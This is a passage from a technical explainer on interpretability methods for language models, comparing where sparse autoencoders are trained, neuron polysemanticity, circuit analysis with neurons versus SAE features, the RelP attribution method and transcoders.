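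Anthropic's scaling experiments don't show how dictionary size should change with vector width either. The detailed case study used the residual stream of a four-layer model and held the input width constant, and the later study used the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet. The SAEs on the four-layer model's MLP and residual stream all had the same number of features, so they can't show how many each site needs.

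None of these studies fits a scaling law at two sites of different widths. A dictionary for the hidden neurons may need more features than one for the output, because hidden activations can also differ within the null space of W_out. How many more is unknown, and nothing suggests that the number of features should grow in proportion to width.

### Mixture-of-experts layers

The hidden neurons are the widest of the three sites only in an ordinary MLP. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. In *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) studied one such layer in Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B. The layer has 128 routed experts with 704 hidden neurons each, and the router selects eight experts per token. It also has a shared expert, which they left unchanged.

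The width of h has at least three possible values, depending on which experts are counted. One expert has 704 hidden neurons, the eight selected experts have 5,632, and all 128 have 90,112, most of which are unused on any given token. The residual stream and the layer's output each have width 2,816. An SAE with 32,768 features would have 5.9 billion weights if trained on all the routed neurons, compared with 185 million if trained on the layer's output.

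When each expert has its own dictionary, the SAE needs fewer weights at the hidden neurons than at the outputs, which reverses the usual order. An expert's hidden vector is a quarter as wide as its output, so 512 features per expert would need 92 million weights in total at the hidden neurons and 369 million at the experts' outputs. Bistras and Johnson chose the outputs, before the layer adds them together. They gave each expert 512 features and used only the dictionaries of the eight experts the router selected. The SAE stores 65,536 features, considers 4,096 on each token and uses up to 32.

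"Dictionary size" could mean either of the first two numbers, so they built a control for each. Both controls assign dictionaries by an expert's rank in the router's ordering, ignoring which expert it is. All the SAEs trained on 10 million tokens:

| SAE | Features stored | Considered per token | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dictionary per expert | 65,536 | 4,096 | 51.8% |
| By rank, same number stored | 65,536 | 65,536 | 48.1% |
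| By rank, same number considered | 4,096 | 4,096 | 45.8% |

Another control kept the 128 dictionaries but shuffled their assignment to experts from passage to passage, and it explained only 38.7%. It clearly helps to know which expert ran. Some of the benefit may come without any learning, because an expert with 704 hidden neurons writes into a subspace of at most 704 dimensions, and its dictionary doesn't have to represent anything outside that subspace.

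The experiment covers one layer and a short training run. Bistras and Johnson already knew the per-expert SAE's results when they trained the controls, and they did not test whether its features were interpretable. They did not train an SAE on the summed output, so the results don't show whether splitting a dictionary by expert is better than the usual method of training on the MLP output.

Their timings also show that doing fewer operations doesn't always shorten training. The per-expert SAE scores one-sixteenth as many features as a control that stores the same number, yet it took 10% to 12% more processor time to train. They had not established why, but suspected overhead from steps such as sending each vector to the right dictionary and multiplying many small matrices.

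## What each site reveals about polysemantic neurons

Of the three sites, only the hidden neurons give an SAE whose decoder entries are themselves neuron weights. Each direction dᵢ has one entry per neuron, so the SAE reconstructs neuron j as

hⱼ ≈ bⱼ + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢⱼ

where bⱼ is that neuron's entry in the decoder bias. The entries for one feature show how it spreads over the neurons, and the entries for one neuron show which features it mixes. If a neuron has a weight of 0.6 for a Korean feature, 0.5 for a citation feature and almost nothing for the rest, we have a possible explanation of why it fires on both.

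At the MLP output, a feature's direction has one entry per coordinate of the output, and a researcher has to get back to the neurons through W_out. Several ways of doing this seem reasonable, but they disagree. Take three neurons whose columns of W_out are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and a feature with output direction (1, 0):

| Method | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product of each column with the direction | 1 | 0 | 1 |
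| Shortest hidden vector that produces the direction | ⅔ | −⅓ | ⅓ |
| Hidden vector that uses the fewest neurons | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The dot products show how much each neuron writes along the direction, but a hidden vector with those entries would produce (2, 1). The other two rows both produce (1, 0) exactly, but only one of them uses neurons 2 and 3. On the residual stream, attention or an earlier layer may have written part of the feature, so this layer's neurons may be unable to produce it in any combination.

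### The Arabic-script feature in neurons

The Arabic-script feature from the one-layer model, for example, has a direction of length 1, so if it were spread evenly over all 512 neurons, each neuron weight would have a magnitude of about 0.044. Bricken and colleagues found 27 neurons with weights of magnitude 0.1 or more, and the three largest in magnitude were all negative.

A ReLU neuron's activation can't go below zero, so a negative weight means that the feature lowers the SAE's reconstruction of that neuron from the level set by the bias and the other active features. The feature therefore consists partly of neurons being less active than they would otherwise be, and anyone looking for neurons that fire on Arabic would miss that part.

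Bricken and colleagues looked for Arabic script in the 20 examples that most strongly activated each neuron. They found it for only one neuron, in a single example. Of that neuron's other examples, 18 were in English and one was in Cyrillic.

They also found that, over about 40 million examples, the neuron whose activations correlated best with the feature's was neuron 489, which fires on many non-English languages. Arabic makes up a small fraction of the text that activates it, and the tokens it promotes most include Russian and Korean ones. They trusted correlation more than picking the neuron with the largest weight, possibly because neurons differ in scale. A neuron whose activations reach 10 can have a larger weight than one whose activations only reach 1, even if the second follows the feature more closely.

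Neuron 489 was also the best match for the model's Hebrew feature, though the correlation was only 0.1. Bricken and colleagues suggest that it makes sense for languages to share neurons, because a passage is rarely in two languages at once. Neuron 489 can then help represent several languages while other neurons indicate which language the text is in.

The neuron most correlated with the base64 feature (0.18) also fires on code, HTML labels and parts of URLs. The neuron with the largest weight in the DNA feature had no DNA among its top examples. But Bricken and colleagues chose both features, along with two others, because simple rules can identify the text they respond to, so these features may not be typical of the dictionary.

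### Dense features in a privileged basis

Neel Nanda measured the spread for a whole dictionary in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023). He trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the 2,048 hidden neurons of a one-layer model with GELU activations and a residual stream of width 512. He excluded the features that fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, which were about 60% of the total.

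For each remaining feature, Nanda squared the decoder weights and calculated what share of the total came from the largest one and from the next nine. He then sorted the features into three groups:

| Group | Rule | Share of features |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron | Largest weight above 35%, next nine below 10% | 3.9% |
| Roughly two to ten neurons | Everything between the other groups | 4.0% |
| Dense | Ten largest weights together below 35% | 92.1% |

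He had expected many more features to rely on a few neurons, since only a sparse set of neurons fires on any given input.

Nanda also found that the neuron basis was still privileged for almost all features. If the neurons were no different from any other set of perpendicular directions, a feature's weights would roughly follow a normal distribution. Nanda tested this using excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are and is zero for a normal distribution. Nearly all the features scored clearly above a baseline of random normal numbers, and the highest scores reached 1,700.

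These two results are compatible because "dense" covers a wide range. Suppose one neuron accounts for 10% of a feature's squared length and the other 2,047 weights are normally distributed. The excess kurtosis is then about

2,048 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9² − 3 ≈ 20

which is far above zero. Yet the ten largest weights account for only about 14% of the squared length, so the feature counts as dense. For a random direction, the ten largest weights would account for about 5%. By the same formula, a score of 1,700 requires one neuron to account for about 91%. Most of Nanda's features therefore involve many neurons, but they favour some neurons much more than a random direction would.

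It is less clear what the layer computes with a dense feature. Nanda could think of a single neuron as collecting evidence and firing once there is enough of it, and perhaps also of a few neurons working together, but he had no comparable picture for dense features. Some simple algebra shows that spreading a feature out doesn't have to destroy the nonlinearity. Suppose a single ReLU neuron computes ReLU(x − t), where x is the input signal and t is a threshold. If n neurons share the feature equally, with input and output weights of 1/√n, their combined output is

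√n · ReLU(x/√n − t) = ReLU(x − t√n)

The response has the same shape, but the threshold is √n times higher. With 100 neurons, the signal has to be ten times as strong to have the same effect, so it also interferes more with any other active features. This assumes that all the weights are positive, which isn't true of the Arabic feature's decoder.

Six of the first eight features that Nanda looked at seemed to make sense, and some of these were dense. One fired on phrases like "and I" and promoted "'ll". A feature for headlines relied mainly on one neuron.

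The 92% could be an overestimate, because Nanda could not rule out that the SAE had added noise to features that are really much sparser. He also found that his code had not kept the decoder directions at length 1. Neither his percentages nor the kurtosis depends directly on length, but the bug could have changed which directions the SAE learned.

The null space of W_out takes up three-quarters of the dimensions of h in this model, and a significant part of each feature's direction lies in it. A feature might therefore look dense because of weights that have no effect on the output.

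Removing the part of each direction that W_out maps to zero wouldn't give a fairer measure. The result is the same as passing the direction through W_out and then applying the pseudoinverse. If a feature is exactly one neuron, that neuron then accounts for only a quarter of the resulting vector's squared length on average, because W_out preserves 512 of 2,048 dimensions. The rest is spread over other neurons, so many one-neuron features would fall below Nanda's 35% threshold and count as dense. An SAE trained on the MLP output has the same problem if a researcher uses the pseudoinverse to map its features back to neurons.

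The encoder shows exactly which neurons made an MLP-output feature fire, but it also can't replace the decoder. The best direction for detecting a feature can differ from the direction that represents it, because the encoder has to avoid responding to overlapping features. In Nanda's SAE, the median cosine similarity between a feature's encoder and decoder directions was only 0.5.

Even so, Nanda thought the savings probably justified training on the MLP output, and he guessed that W_out would not change the features much. Someone who mainly wants the features could train there, though the neuron weights would be harder to recover.

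### When a neuron's meanings cannot be separated

An SAE on the hidden neurons can separate a neuron's meanings only if h differs between them. In the earlier example of polysemanticity without superposition, the loss was lower when the single on/off neuron fired on two of the four inputs. Since h is the same for both, the SAE can't separate them.

The calculation works for any number of inputs. If the neuron fires on k of N equally common inputs, each followed by a different token, the average loss is

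(k/N) ln k + (1 − k/N) ln(N − k)

With 100 inputs, a neuron that fires on one gives a loss of 4.55, and a neuron that fires on 50 gives 3.91. The second loss is lower because an on/off signal carries the most information when it is on half the time. The best neuron for prediction is therefore about as polysemantic as possible.

The incentive to merge features depends on the loss function. With squared error on the predicted probabilities, a neuron that fires on one input out of four gives the same average error, ½, as a neuron that fires on two. Bricken and colleagues point out that their SAE is trained on squared error and therefore does not have the same incentive.

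They worked out the example after trying to train transformers without superposition. They had pushed the hidden activations to be sparse, in some cases until only one neuron could fire at a time, but individual neurons were still polysemantic, so they gave up on designing a monosemantic model and turned to decomposing an ordinary one. Real neurons aren't binary, so the formula doesn't predict how polysemantic they will be, but it shows why removing superposition isn't enough to make them monosemantic.

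The sparse neuron with three meanings, described earlier, is a different case because the model could tell its meanings apart by combining the neuron's activation with the residual stream.

Simply adding the two can achieve this. Suppose the neuron raises the logits of tokens X, Y and Z by 4 each, and what is already in the stream raises X and another token, P, by 4 each. If these are the only four tokens, X has a probability of 33% from the neuron alone and 49% from the stream alone. Together they give X a logit of 8 and the others 4, so its probability rises to 95%. In a different context, the stream could raise Y instead of X, with no change in the neuron.

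So a description of the neuron based on h would be accurate but would suggest that the model distinguishes the three contexts less well than it does. A researcher could test this by checking whether the model makes different predictions in each context. An SAE on the residual stream after the MLP receives both contributions and could learn a separate feature for each context, although its decoder wouldn't show that the three features share a neuron.

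This helps explain why Chen and Olah, in Anthropic's research notes, preferred to keep superposition inside the MLP. When features share neurons but activate them in different overall patterns, h contains the information an SAE needs to separate them. They considered it counterproductive to force activations to be sparse, because doing so had replaced this kind of superposition with one that an SAE on h can't undo.

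### Finding groups of neurons without an SAE

If features are patterns over neurons, one could also look for those patterns directly. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, did this with semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation. They collected the hidden vectors for many tokens as the columns of a matrix A and approximated it as

A ≈ ZY

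Each column of Z is a feature, with one weight per neuron. Each column of Y gives how strongly the features contribute to one token, and its entries cannot be negative. Ordinary nonnegative matrix factorisation also requires Z to be nonnegative, which doesn't suit the hidden neurons of most current models because their activations can be negative.

An SAE on hidden neurons also approximates h as a sum of directions with nonnegative coefficients. The main difference is that an SAE limits the number of features active on each token, while Shafran and colleagues limit the number of neurons in each feature by setting all but the largest weights in each column of Z to zero. Their features involve few neurons by construction, so they are not evidence against Nanda's finding that most SAE features are dense.

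Y also records which tokens contributed to each feature, which makes the features easier to label. But there is no encoder to compute Y for new text, so Shafran and colleagues tested each feature on new sentences by calculating the cosine similarity between its direction and the hidden vectors.

The days of the week are their clearest example of features sharing neurons. The features for Monday to Sunday shared many of their strongest neurons, but each also had neurons of its own. Saturday and Sunday shared more neurons with each other than with the other five days.

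Amplifying the shared neurons in GPT-2 Large after the prompt "I think that" raised the logits of all seven days by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying the neurons exclusive to one day raised that day's logit by between 0.5 and 4.5 and usually lowered the others. The only two exceptions were that Thursday's neurons slightly raised Wednesday's logit and Saturday's slightly raised Sunday's. Tuesday's neurons worked mostly by suppression, raising Tuesday's logit by 0.5 and lowering every other day's by at least 2.2.

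By this account, one neuron can belong to several features because the model builds specific concepts from shared parts. That explains a neuron that fires on all the weekdays, but not one that fires on Korean text and HTTP requests. The weekday neuron is arguably not polysemantic, since "day of the week" describes everything it fires on.

On a test of whether features respond to text that matches their descriptions, the factorisation did about as well as public SAEs trained on the MLP outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. It did better than SAEs of the same size trained on the same hidden vectors. The first comparison changes both the site and the method, and the second uses SAEs with only 100 features, far fewer than usual, so neither gives much evidence about the choice of site.

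Shafran and colleagues tested fewer than 500 features per layer, although one MLP in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons. A dictionary that small can reveal useful groups of neurons, but it can't list everything a polysemantic neuron takes part in. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that there are still few systematic comparisons with SAEs at large scale.

### Neurons in larger, gated models

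Bricken and colleagues had good reason to think the neurons of their one-layer model were uninterpretable, since the median neuron scored zero in blind ratings. The result may not carry over to Llama 3.1 8B, because that model has 458,752 gated hidden neurons across 32 layers.

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) used a language model to describe each of Llama's hidden neurons. Because a gated neuron multiplies two factors, its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so they described the two directions separately. One neuron is strongly positive on text about the eastern Sierra and the East Coast, and strongly negative on text about Portland and Puget Sound. A single neuron can thus have two meanings, but it can't express both on the same token because its activation can't be positive and negative at once. An SAE would need two features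 to represent them, with opposite weights on the neuron.

Choi and colleagues scored the descriptions much as Cunningham and colleagues did, by how well a model could use them to predict activations on new text. On 100 random neurons, the automated descriptions averaged 0.61 and a human expert's averaged 0.55. With a scoring model not specially trained for the task, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34.

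These scores don't show that Llama's neurons are less polysemantic than the one-layer model's. Four-fifths of the test passages were those that activated the neuron most strongly and the rest were random, whereas the blind ratings of the one-layer model covered the whole range of activations. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that the neurons with the most influence on a behaviour sometimes have activations well below the strongest ones tested. They also found neurons labelled "bible" that were active on text with no biblical content.

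Describing each neuron with a single phrase can also hide its other meanings. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) criticizes description methods in general for this, including that of Choi and colleagues. *NeuronScope* (2026) gives several descriptions for one neuron in layer 5 of a LLaMA model. The neuron responds to words like "calculate" and "compute", to the beginnings of comments and code sections, and to incomplete or faulty code. These patterns are different but more closely related than citations and Korean text.

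Neurons can appear much less polysemantic when examined on only one kind of input. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes one neuron in the first MLP of Llama 3 8B that fires on numbers above 100, another that fires on numbers ending in 8, and a third that fires on numbers near 17 or 170. The test used only the numbers from 0 to 300, so the same neurons may behave entirely differently on ordinary prose. Arora and colleagues find that small sets of Llama's hidden neurons can control particular behaviours, but each of those neurons could still have several meanings.

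Whether a neuron looks polysemantic also depends on what counts as a separate meaning. A neuron that fires on "bank" in texts about both money and rivers might look polysemantic when it is only detecting the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that in 12-layer models such as GPT-2 and BERT, fewer than 1% of the hidden neurons in any layer strongly distinguish the senses of a word. A measure of superposition based on words with several senses could therefore count neurons that respond to a shared spelling as evidence of superposition. The percentage may be different in Llama, which has gated MLPs instead of the ordinary ones in these models.

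Some evidence suggests that gated MLPs can learn specialised neurons. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) reports on MLPs trained on artificial data with a known cluster structure. In the version with Llama's type of gating, about 249 of the 4,096 neurons accounted for nearly all of the layer's importance. About 58% of these had weights aligned with a single cluster, and 72% of that group also got more than half of their activation energy from their own cluster. So roughly 41% of the important neurons were monosemantic by a fairly lenient standard. The figure for a real language model could be much lower, because language doesn't come in neatly separated clusters.

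None of these studies repeats the blind, full-range rating on a large gated model, so we don't know whether its neurons are more or less polysemantic than those studied in 2023. It would also help to train an SAE on Llama's hidden neurons, which the large public suites leave out, and count how many unrelated features have a large decoder weight on each neuron.

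## Which site supports circuit analysis

Knowing which features are active on a token doesn't show how the model gets from input to answer. To find out, researchers look for a circuit, a small part of the model's computation that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. A circuit is a graph. Its nodes are units such as hidden neurons or SAE features, often with a separate node for each token position, and its edges record how strongly one node affects another. The hook site determines which units can be nodes.

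### Faithfulness and completeness

To test a circuit, researchers choose a number m that measures the behaviour, such as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" after "The parents". They then run the model with every unit outside the circuit fixed at its average value over a dataset, which they call mean ablation. If C is the circuit, M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every unit ablated, then

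faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness is the same fraction when researchers ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model intact, so a lower value is better. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

A circuit can score well on faithfulness but badly on completeness. Suppose two groups of neurons can each produce the full logit difference without the other. A circuit that contains only one group has a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1, because the model produces the same logit difference without it.

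### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from SAE features in Pythia-70M. They trained SAEs with 32,768 features each on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer, but not on the hidden neurons.

At each site, the vector equals the SAE's reconstruction plus its error, x = x̂ + ε. Replacing the vector with this sum leaves the model's output unchanged, but makes each feature activation and error a step of the computation that can be altered. For the inputs "The teacher" and "The teachers", let m be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The indirect effect of a node (a feature activation or an error) is the change in m when the model runs on the first input but the node takes its value from the second.

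Measuring this exactly takes a separate run for each node. Attribution patching estimates it for all of them at once:

estimated effect = (gradient of m with respect to the node) × (new value − old value)

If a feature's activation falls from 3 to 1 and the gradient is −0.5, the estimated effect is +1. An estimate from a single gradient can be wrong when m doesn't change linearly with the activation, and Marks and colleagues found that the estimates were too small in the first MLP and the early residual stream. They therefore used integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over ten points between the two values. They then kept the nodes whose estimated effect passed a threshold.

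Edges are harder to compute at the residual stream than elsewhere. One layer's stream can affect the next directly or through the attention and MLP layers between them, and those indirect paths already have their own edges. Marks and colleagues subtract the indirect effects, so an edge between two stream features measures only the remaining effect.

In tests on four kinds of subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 feature nodes on average accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Ablating a few feature nodes removed the behaviour, but doing the same with neurons required ablating hundreds.

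Individual circuits varied around the average. The circuit examined most closely, for verbs that come after a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like"), had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21. It was still readable. Some features detected whether the subject was singular or plural, others detected the clause, and later ones promoted the matching verb forms.

Counting nodes also favors features over neurons. An error node represents an entire 512-dimensional vector, so a circuit can include everything an SAE missed by adding a single node. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison with neurons unfair, and repeated the test without error nodes. Leaving out the errors at the MLP and attention outputs did moderate damage, while leaving out those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

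Marks and colleagues also used the circuits to make a classifier rely less on gender. They trained the classifier to identify people's professions from data in which gender predicted profession perfectly, then removed the features that a person judged irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, its accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and its agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

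These results made neurons look like a poor basis for circuits, but a footnote in the paper defines a neuron as any coordinate of an internal vector, whether or not it follows a nonlinearity. That definition includes the coordinates of an MLP output, even though the output has no privileged basis.

### The missing baseline

Arora and colleagues argue that earlier work had used the wrong neurons, and they repeated the comparison with hidden neurons included. They used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and the same four agreement tasks. For each task, they ranked the units on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the resulting circuits on 40 others. The SAEs came from Llama Scope, in its 8× size. They compared these units:

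| Site | Raw coordinates | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons | Yes | No |
| MLP output | Yes | Yes |
| Attention output | Yes | Yes |
| Residual stream | Yes | Yes |

Marks and colleagues had used integrated gradients. With that method, this comparison produced the hundredfold difference in circuit size mentioned earlier between hidden neurons and MLP output coordinates, and SAE features performed somewhat better.

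A ranking method called RelP closed the remaining gap. With it, about 200 hidden neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP also improved the results for MLP output coordinates and the raw residual stream, but it helped SAEs on the MLP output only slightly and didn't help SAEs on the residual stream. So the choice of site accounts for the hundredfold difference between the two kinds of neuron, but the claim that neurons match SAE features also depends on the attribution method.

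The experiment compares raw hidden neurons with SAEs trained elsewhere, so the table has an empty cell for SAEs trained on the hidden neurons. This gap matters more for choosing where to train an SAE. An SAE trained on the hidden neurons might have given smaller circuits than any of the options tested, or it might have added reconstruction errors without making the circuits smaller. Llama Scope has no such SAEs, so testing this would have meant training them.

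### How RelP ranks neurons

RelP changes how gradients flow backwards through the model without changing what the model computes. It treats each nonlinear operation as multiplication by a constant computed from the current input. For example, Llama's MLPs use the SiLU function, x · σ(x), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. SiLU reaches its minimum, about −0.28, at x = −1.28, where its gradient is zero. Multiplying the gradient by x therefore suggests that the input contributes nothing, although setting it to zero would raise the output by 0.28. RelP freezes σ(x) at 0.22 and gets the correct contribution, 0.22 × −1.28 = −0.28.

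Integrated gradients would also get this example right, but it has to average the gradient over several points. Arora and colleagues used ten backward passes for it and one for RelP. They suggest that integrated gradients is also imprecise because it estimates an integral from a few samples.

RelP freezes the attention weights and the normalisation denominator in the same way. A gated MLP needs another adjustment because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Multiplying the gradient by the input would count their product twice, so RelP halves the gradient at that step. With this rule, the attributions to a layer's inputs add up to the attribution of its output.

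RelP may not be better at ranking every kind of unit. Arora and colleagues also tried it on a benchmark whose units are attention heads and whole MLPs. On Llama 3.1, RelP's average error was 0.08, compared with 0.10 and 0.16 for two versions of integrated gradients, but a form of attribution patching also scored 0.08. RelP's advantage may be larger for individual neurons.

### How far the result goes

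The advantage of hidden neurons over MLP output coordinates seems robust. Arora and colleagues found it again when they ranked units using single sentences instead of pairs, and when they ablated units by setting them to zero. Circuits of hidden neurons were again about 100 times smaller in Gemma 2 2B, and they were also much smaller in Gemma 2 9B. In both models they came close to the Gemma Scope SAEs, and increasing the SAE in the smaller model from about 16,000 features to 65,000 made little difference.

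The privileged basis of the hidden neurons probably explains this. Suppose an MLP distinguishes singular from plural subjects by writing along one direction spread evenly over the 4,096 coordinates of its output. A circuit built from output coordinates then needs 2,048 of them to keep half of the effect. If one hidden neuron writes along that direction, a circuit built from hidden neurons can keep the whole effect with that neuron alone.

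An appendix gives some evidence for this. Attribution scores varied more across hidden neurons than across other raw coordinates and had more extreme values, so a circuit built from the highest-scoring units first needs fewer of them. The neurons' roles also made sense. In sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", the important neurons at "secretaries" were mostly in the middle layers and encoded the number of the noun, while those at "cars", just before the verb, were mostly in the last layers and encoded the number of the verb. One neuron in layer 17 fired on plural nouns in several languages. The automatic labels for many other neurons were harder to connect to the task.

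A circuit of 200 neurons also relies on parts of the model that aren't included in that count. The ablation affects only units of the kind under test, so when Arora and colleagues keep 200 hidden neurons and hold the rest fixed, every attention head still runs. Holding most of the residual stream fixed interferes with attention as well, which makes circuits there harder to compare with circuits at the MLP. The 200 nodes can also have many connections. When Arora and colleagues traced edges among the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to get above 80% faithfulness.

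### Circuits that people can read

To test whether neuron circuits explain more than verb agreement, Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Anthropic researchers had studied the same problem in Claude using learned features. For the Dallas question, 257 neurons in Llama met the threshold for effect on the answer. Arora and colleagues picked 23 with meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. Changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer most of the 50 questions with the state instead of its capital.

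This is good evidence that individual neurons can have a consistent effect, but the diagram is tidy in large part because the researchers chose its 23 neurons by hand and left out 12 others that were active on every task.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates much of this work. The system describes each neuron by how much each input token contributed to its activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output. It groups neurons that are similar in both respects, and language models then label the groups. The automatic labels were compared with an expert's on eight groups that people had made for the Dallas question. They predicted input contributions about as well as the expert's labels (an average correlation of 0.77, against 0.78 for the expert's) and output contributions better (0.81 against 0.65).

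The groups also had plausible effects. Zeroing the group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. In another test, Arora and colleagues used a prompt that led Llama to give harmful medical advice in 28% of its responses. When they zeroed 13 neurons associated with redirecting the user to safer advice, this rose to 88%, although the share of incoherent responses also rose, from 5% to 21%.

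*ADAG* also found a problem with labelling neurons by the words around the token where they fire, because in Llama the preceding eight tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. ADAG could use SAE features instead of neurons, but the paper doesn't compare the two. Its results show that circuits of hidden neurons can be useful, but they aren't evidence that circuits at other sites would be worse.

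### The input-side problem

It is much easier to calculate what an SAE feature adds to later layers than to calculate what made it fire. Take an SAE on the hidden neurons of a plain MLP. If p is the encoder row for a feature, then its score before the threshold is, up to a constant,

p · h = Σⱼ pⱼ σ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

where x is the MLP's input, wⱼ is the row of W_in for neuron j, and σ is the MLP's nonlinearity. To find out how an earlier feature affects the score, a researcher has to follow it through every neuron with a sizeable weight, each with its own nonlinearity. Most SAE features involve many neurons, so this sum can have thousands of terms.

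Training on the MLP output doesn't help, because a feature's score there is still a weighted sum of the same neurons' activations. On the residual stream, the score also depends on the neurons of every earlier MLP.

A researcher can measure how an earlier feature affects a later one on a single input by changing the earlier feature or taking a gradient. But Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that researchers can learn little about other inputs from such a measurement. Suppose a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature in one sentence. English surnames might activate the later feature too, and in other sentences the Polish surname feature might have no effect on it.

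Averaging an earlier feature's effect over many inputs can hide its connection to a later feature. Let u and v be the activations of two earlier features, and suppose a later feature adds up two neurons, ReLU(u − v) and ReLU(v − u), so that its activation is |u − v|. Raising u by a small amount raises this activation when u is larger than v and lowers it by the same amount when v is larger. If both cases are equally common, the average effect of u is zero, even though changing u changes the later feature's activation on every input.

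Hidden neurons don't have this problem in a plain MLP, since each one has only a single nonlinearity. Ignoring the scaling by normalisation, an earlier neuron i adds hᵢ (cᵢ · wⱼ) to the input of a later neuron j, where cᵢ is neuron i's column of W_out and wⱼ is neuron j's input weight vector. The dot product depends only on the model's weights, so it is the same for every input to the model. A gated neuron is harder to analyse because it multiplies two such inputs. Training an SAE on h loses this advantage, since each SAE feature combines many neurons.

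### Transcoders

If the difficulty comes from reading features after the nonlinearity, one solution is to read them before it. In its January 2024 research notes, Anthropic described training sparse networks to predict activations at a later point in the model instead of reconstructing their own input. One version took the residual stream before an MLP and predicted the MLP's output. It produced interpretable features. The team couldn't say whether these were better or worse than an SAE's, but thought they would make circuit analysis much easier.

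Dunefsky and colleagues developed this version, the transcoder, and worked out how to trace circuits through it. A transcoder is itself a wide MLP with one hidden layer:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

They train it to minimise

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

An SAE on the MLP output minimises almost the same quantity, but its encoder reads m, while a transcoder's encoder reads x. Each transcoder feature therefore has one nonlinearity between the stream it reads from and the stream it writes to. If dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i in one layer and eₖ is the encoder row of feature k in a later layer, the first feature's direct contribution to the second's score is

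zᵢ (dᵢ · eₖ)

again apart from normalisation. The activation zᵢ depends on the input, but the dot product is fixed. A researcher can list every earlier feature that would directly activate feature k without running the model on any text. For the Polish surname example, this would show whether an English surname feature has a similar connection.

The same calculation works for tokens. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the encoder row of a feature in GPT-2 small's first MLP by the embedding of every token. The highest-scoring tokens were endings such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature probably detects Eastern European, mainly Polish, surnames. Connections that pass through attention still depend on how much attention each token receives, which varies with the input.

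The fixed dot product lets researchers analyze the model's weights separately from its behavior on a particular text, which isn't possible across an MLP with an SAE. It doesn't determine whether the later feature will fire, since that also depends on the feature's other inputs and its threshold.

### Transcoders against SAEs

A transcoder must predict the MLP's output without receiving it as input, which is harder than reconstructing it. Dunefsky and colleagues nevertheless found little sign that transcoders give worse reconstructions or less interpretable features than SAEs trained on the MLP output. In GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, transcoders raised the model's loss no more than the SAEs did for a given number of active features. However, the researchers had tuned the learning rate for transcoders and used the same one for the SAEs, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage.

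To compare interpretability, they rated 50 random features from a Pythia-410M transcoder and 50 from an SAE, without knowing which was which. They judged 41 of the transcoder's features interpretable and 38 of the SAE's, a difference that could easily be chance. Of the interpretable features, 16 from the SAE seemed to fire on a single token whatever the context, compared with 6 from the transcoder. They had trained this SAE on the MLP's input so that both encoders would read the same vector, so the ratings don't compare transcoders with SAEs at any of the three usual sites.

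*DifFRACT* (2026) reports a more closely matched comparison, though in an image generator, FLUX.1. It uses the same architecture and training for transcoders and MLP-output SAEs, in two streams at each of three depths. At equal L0, the transcoders' reconstruction error was similar or slightly lower in all six cases. So a researcher who would otherwise train on the MLP output can probably get the input-side connections without losing reconstruction accuracy.

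A skip transcoder is a transcoder with an added linear map, learned in training, from the MLP's input to its output. Its features need to account only for what a linear map can't. This should make reconstruction easier, but the linear map's part of the output isn't broken into features that a person could label.

### Cross-layer transcoders

Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the outputs of that layer's MLP and every later MLP, so one feature can represent what the model does over several layers. In the earlier example, layers 5 and 6 jointly wrote the French and legal features. A cross-layer feature for French could read the stream before layer 5, then write (½, ½) at layer 5 and (½, −½) at layer 6. A legal feature could write (½, ½) at layer 5 and (−½, ½) at layer 6. On a French legal contract, the two features together write (1,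 1) at layer 5 and (0, 0) at layer 6, as the model did.

A cross-layer transcoder makes circuits shorter, because two features replace a chain of partial ones, but it needs many more weights. In a model with 32 layers, a feature in the first layer needs 32 decoder directions, one in the second needs 31, and so on. If each layer of Llama 3.1 8B had 32,768 features, a cross-layer transcoder would have about 75 billion weights, compared with 8.6 billion for 32 ordinary transcoders.

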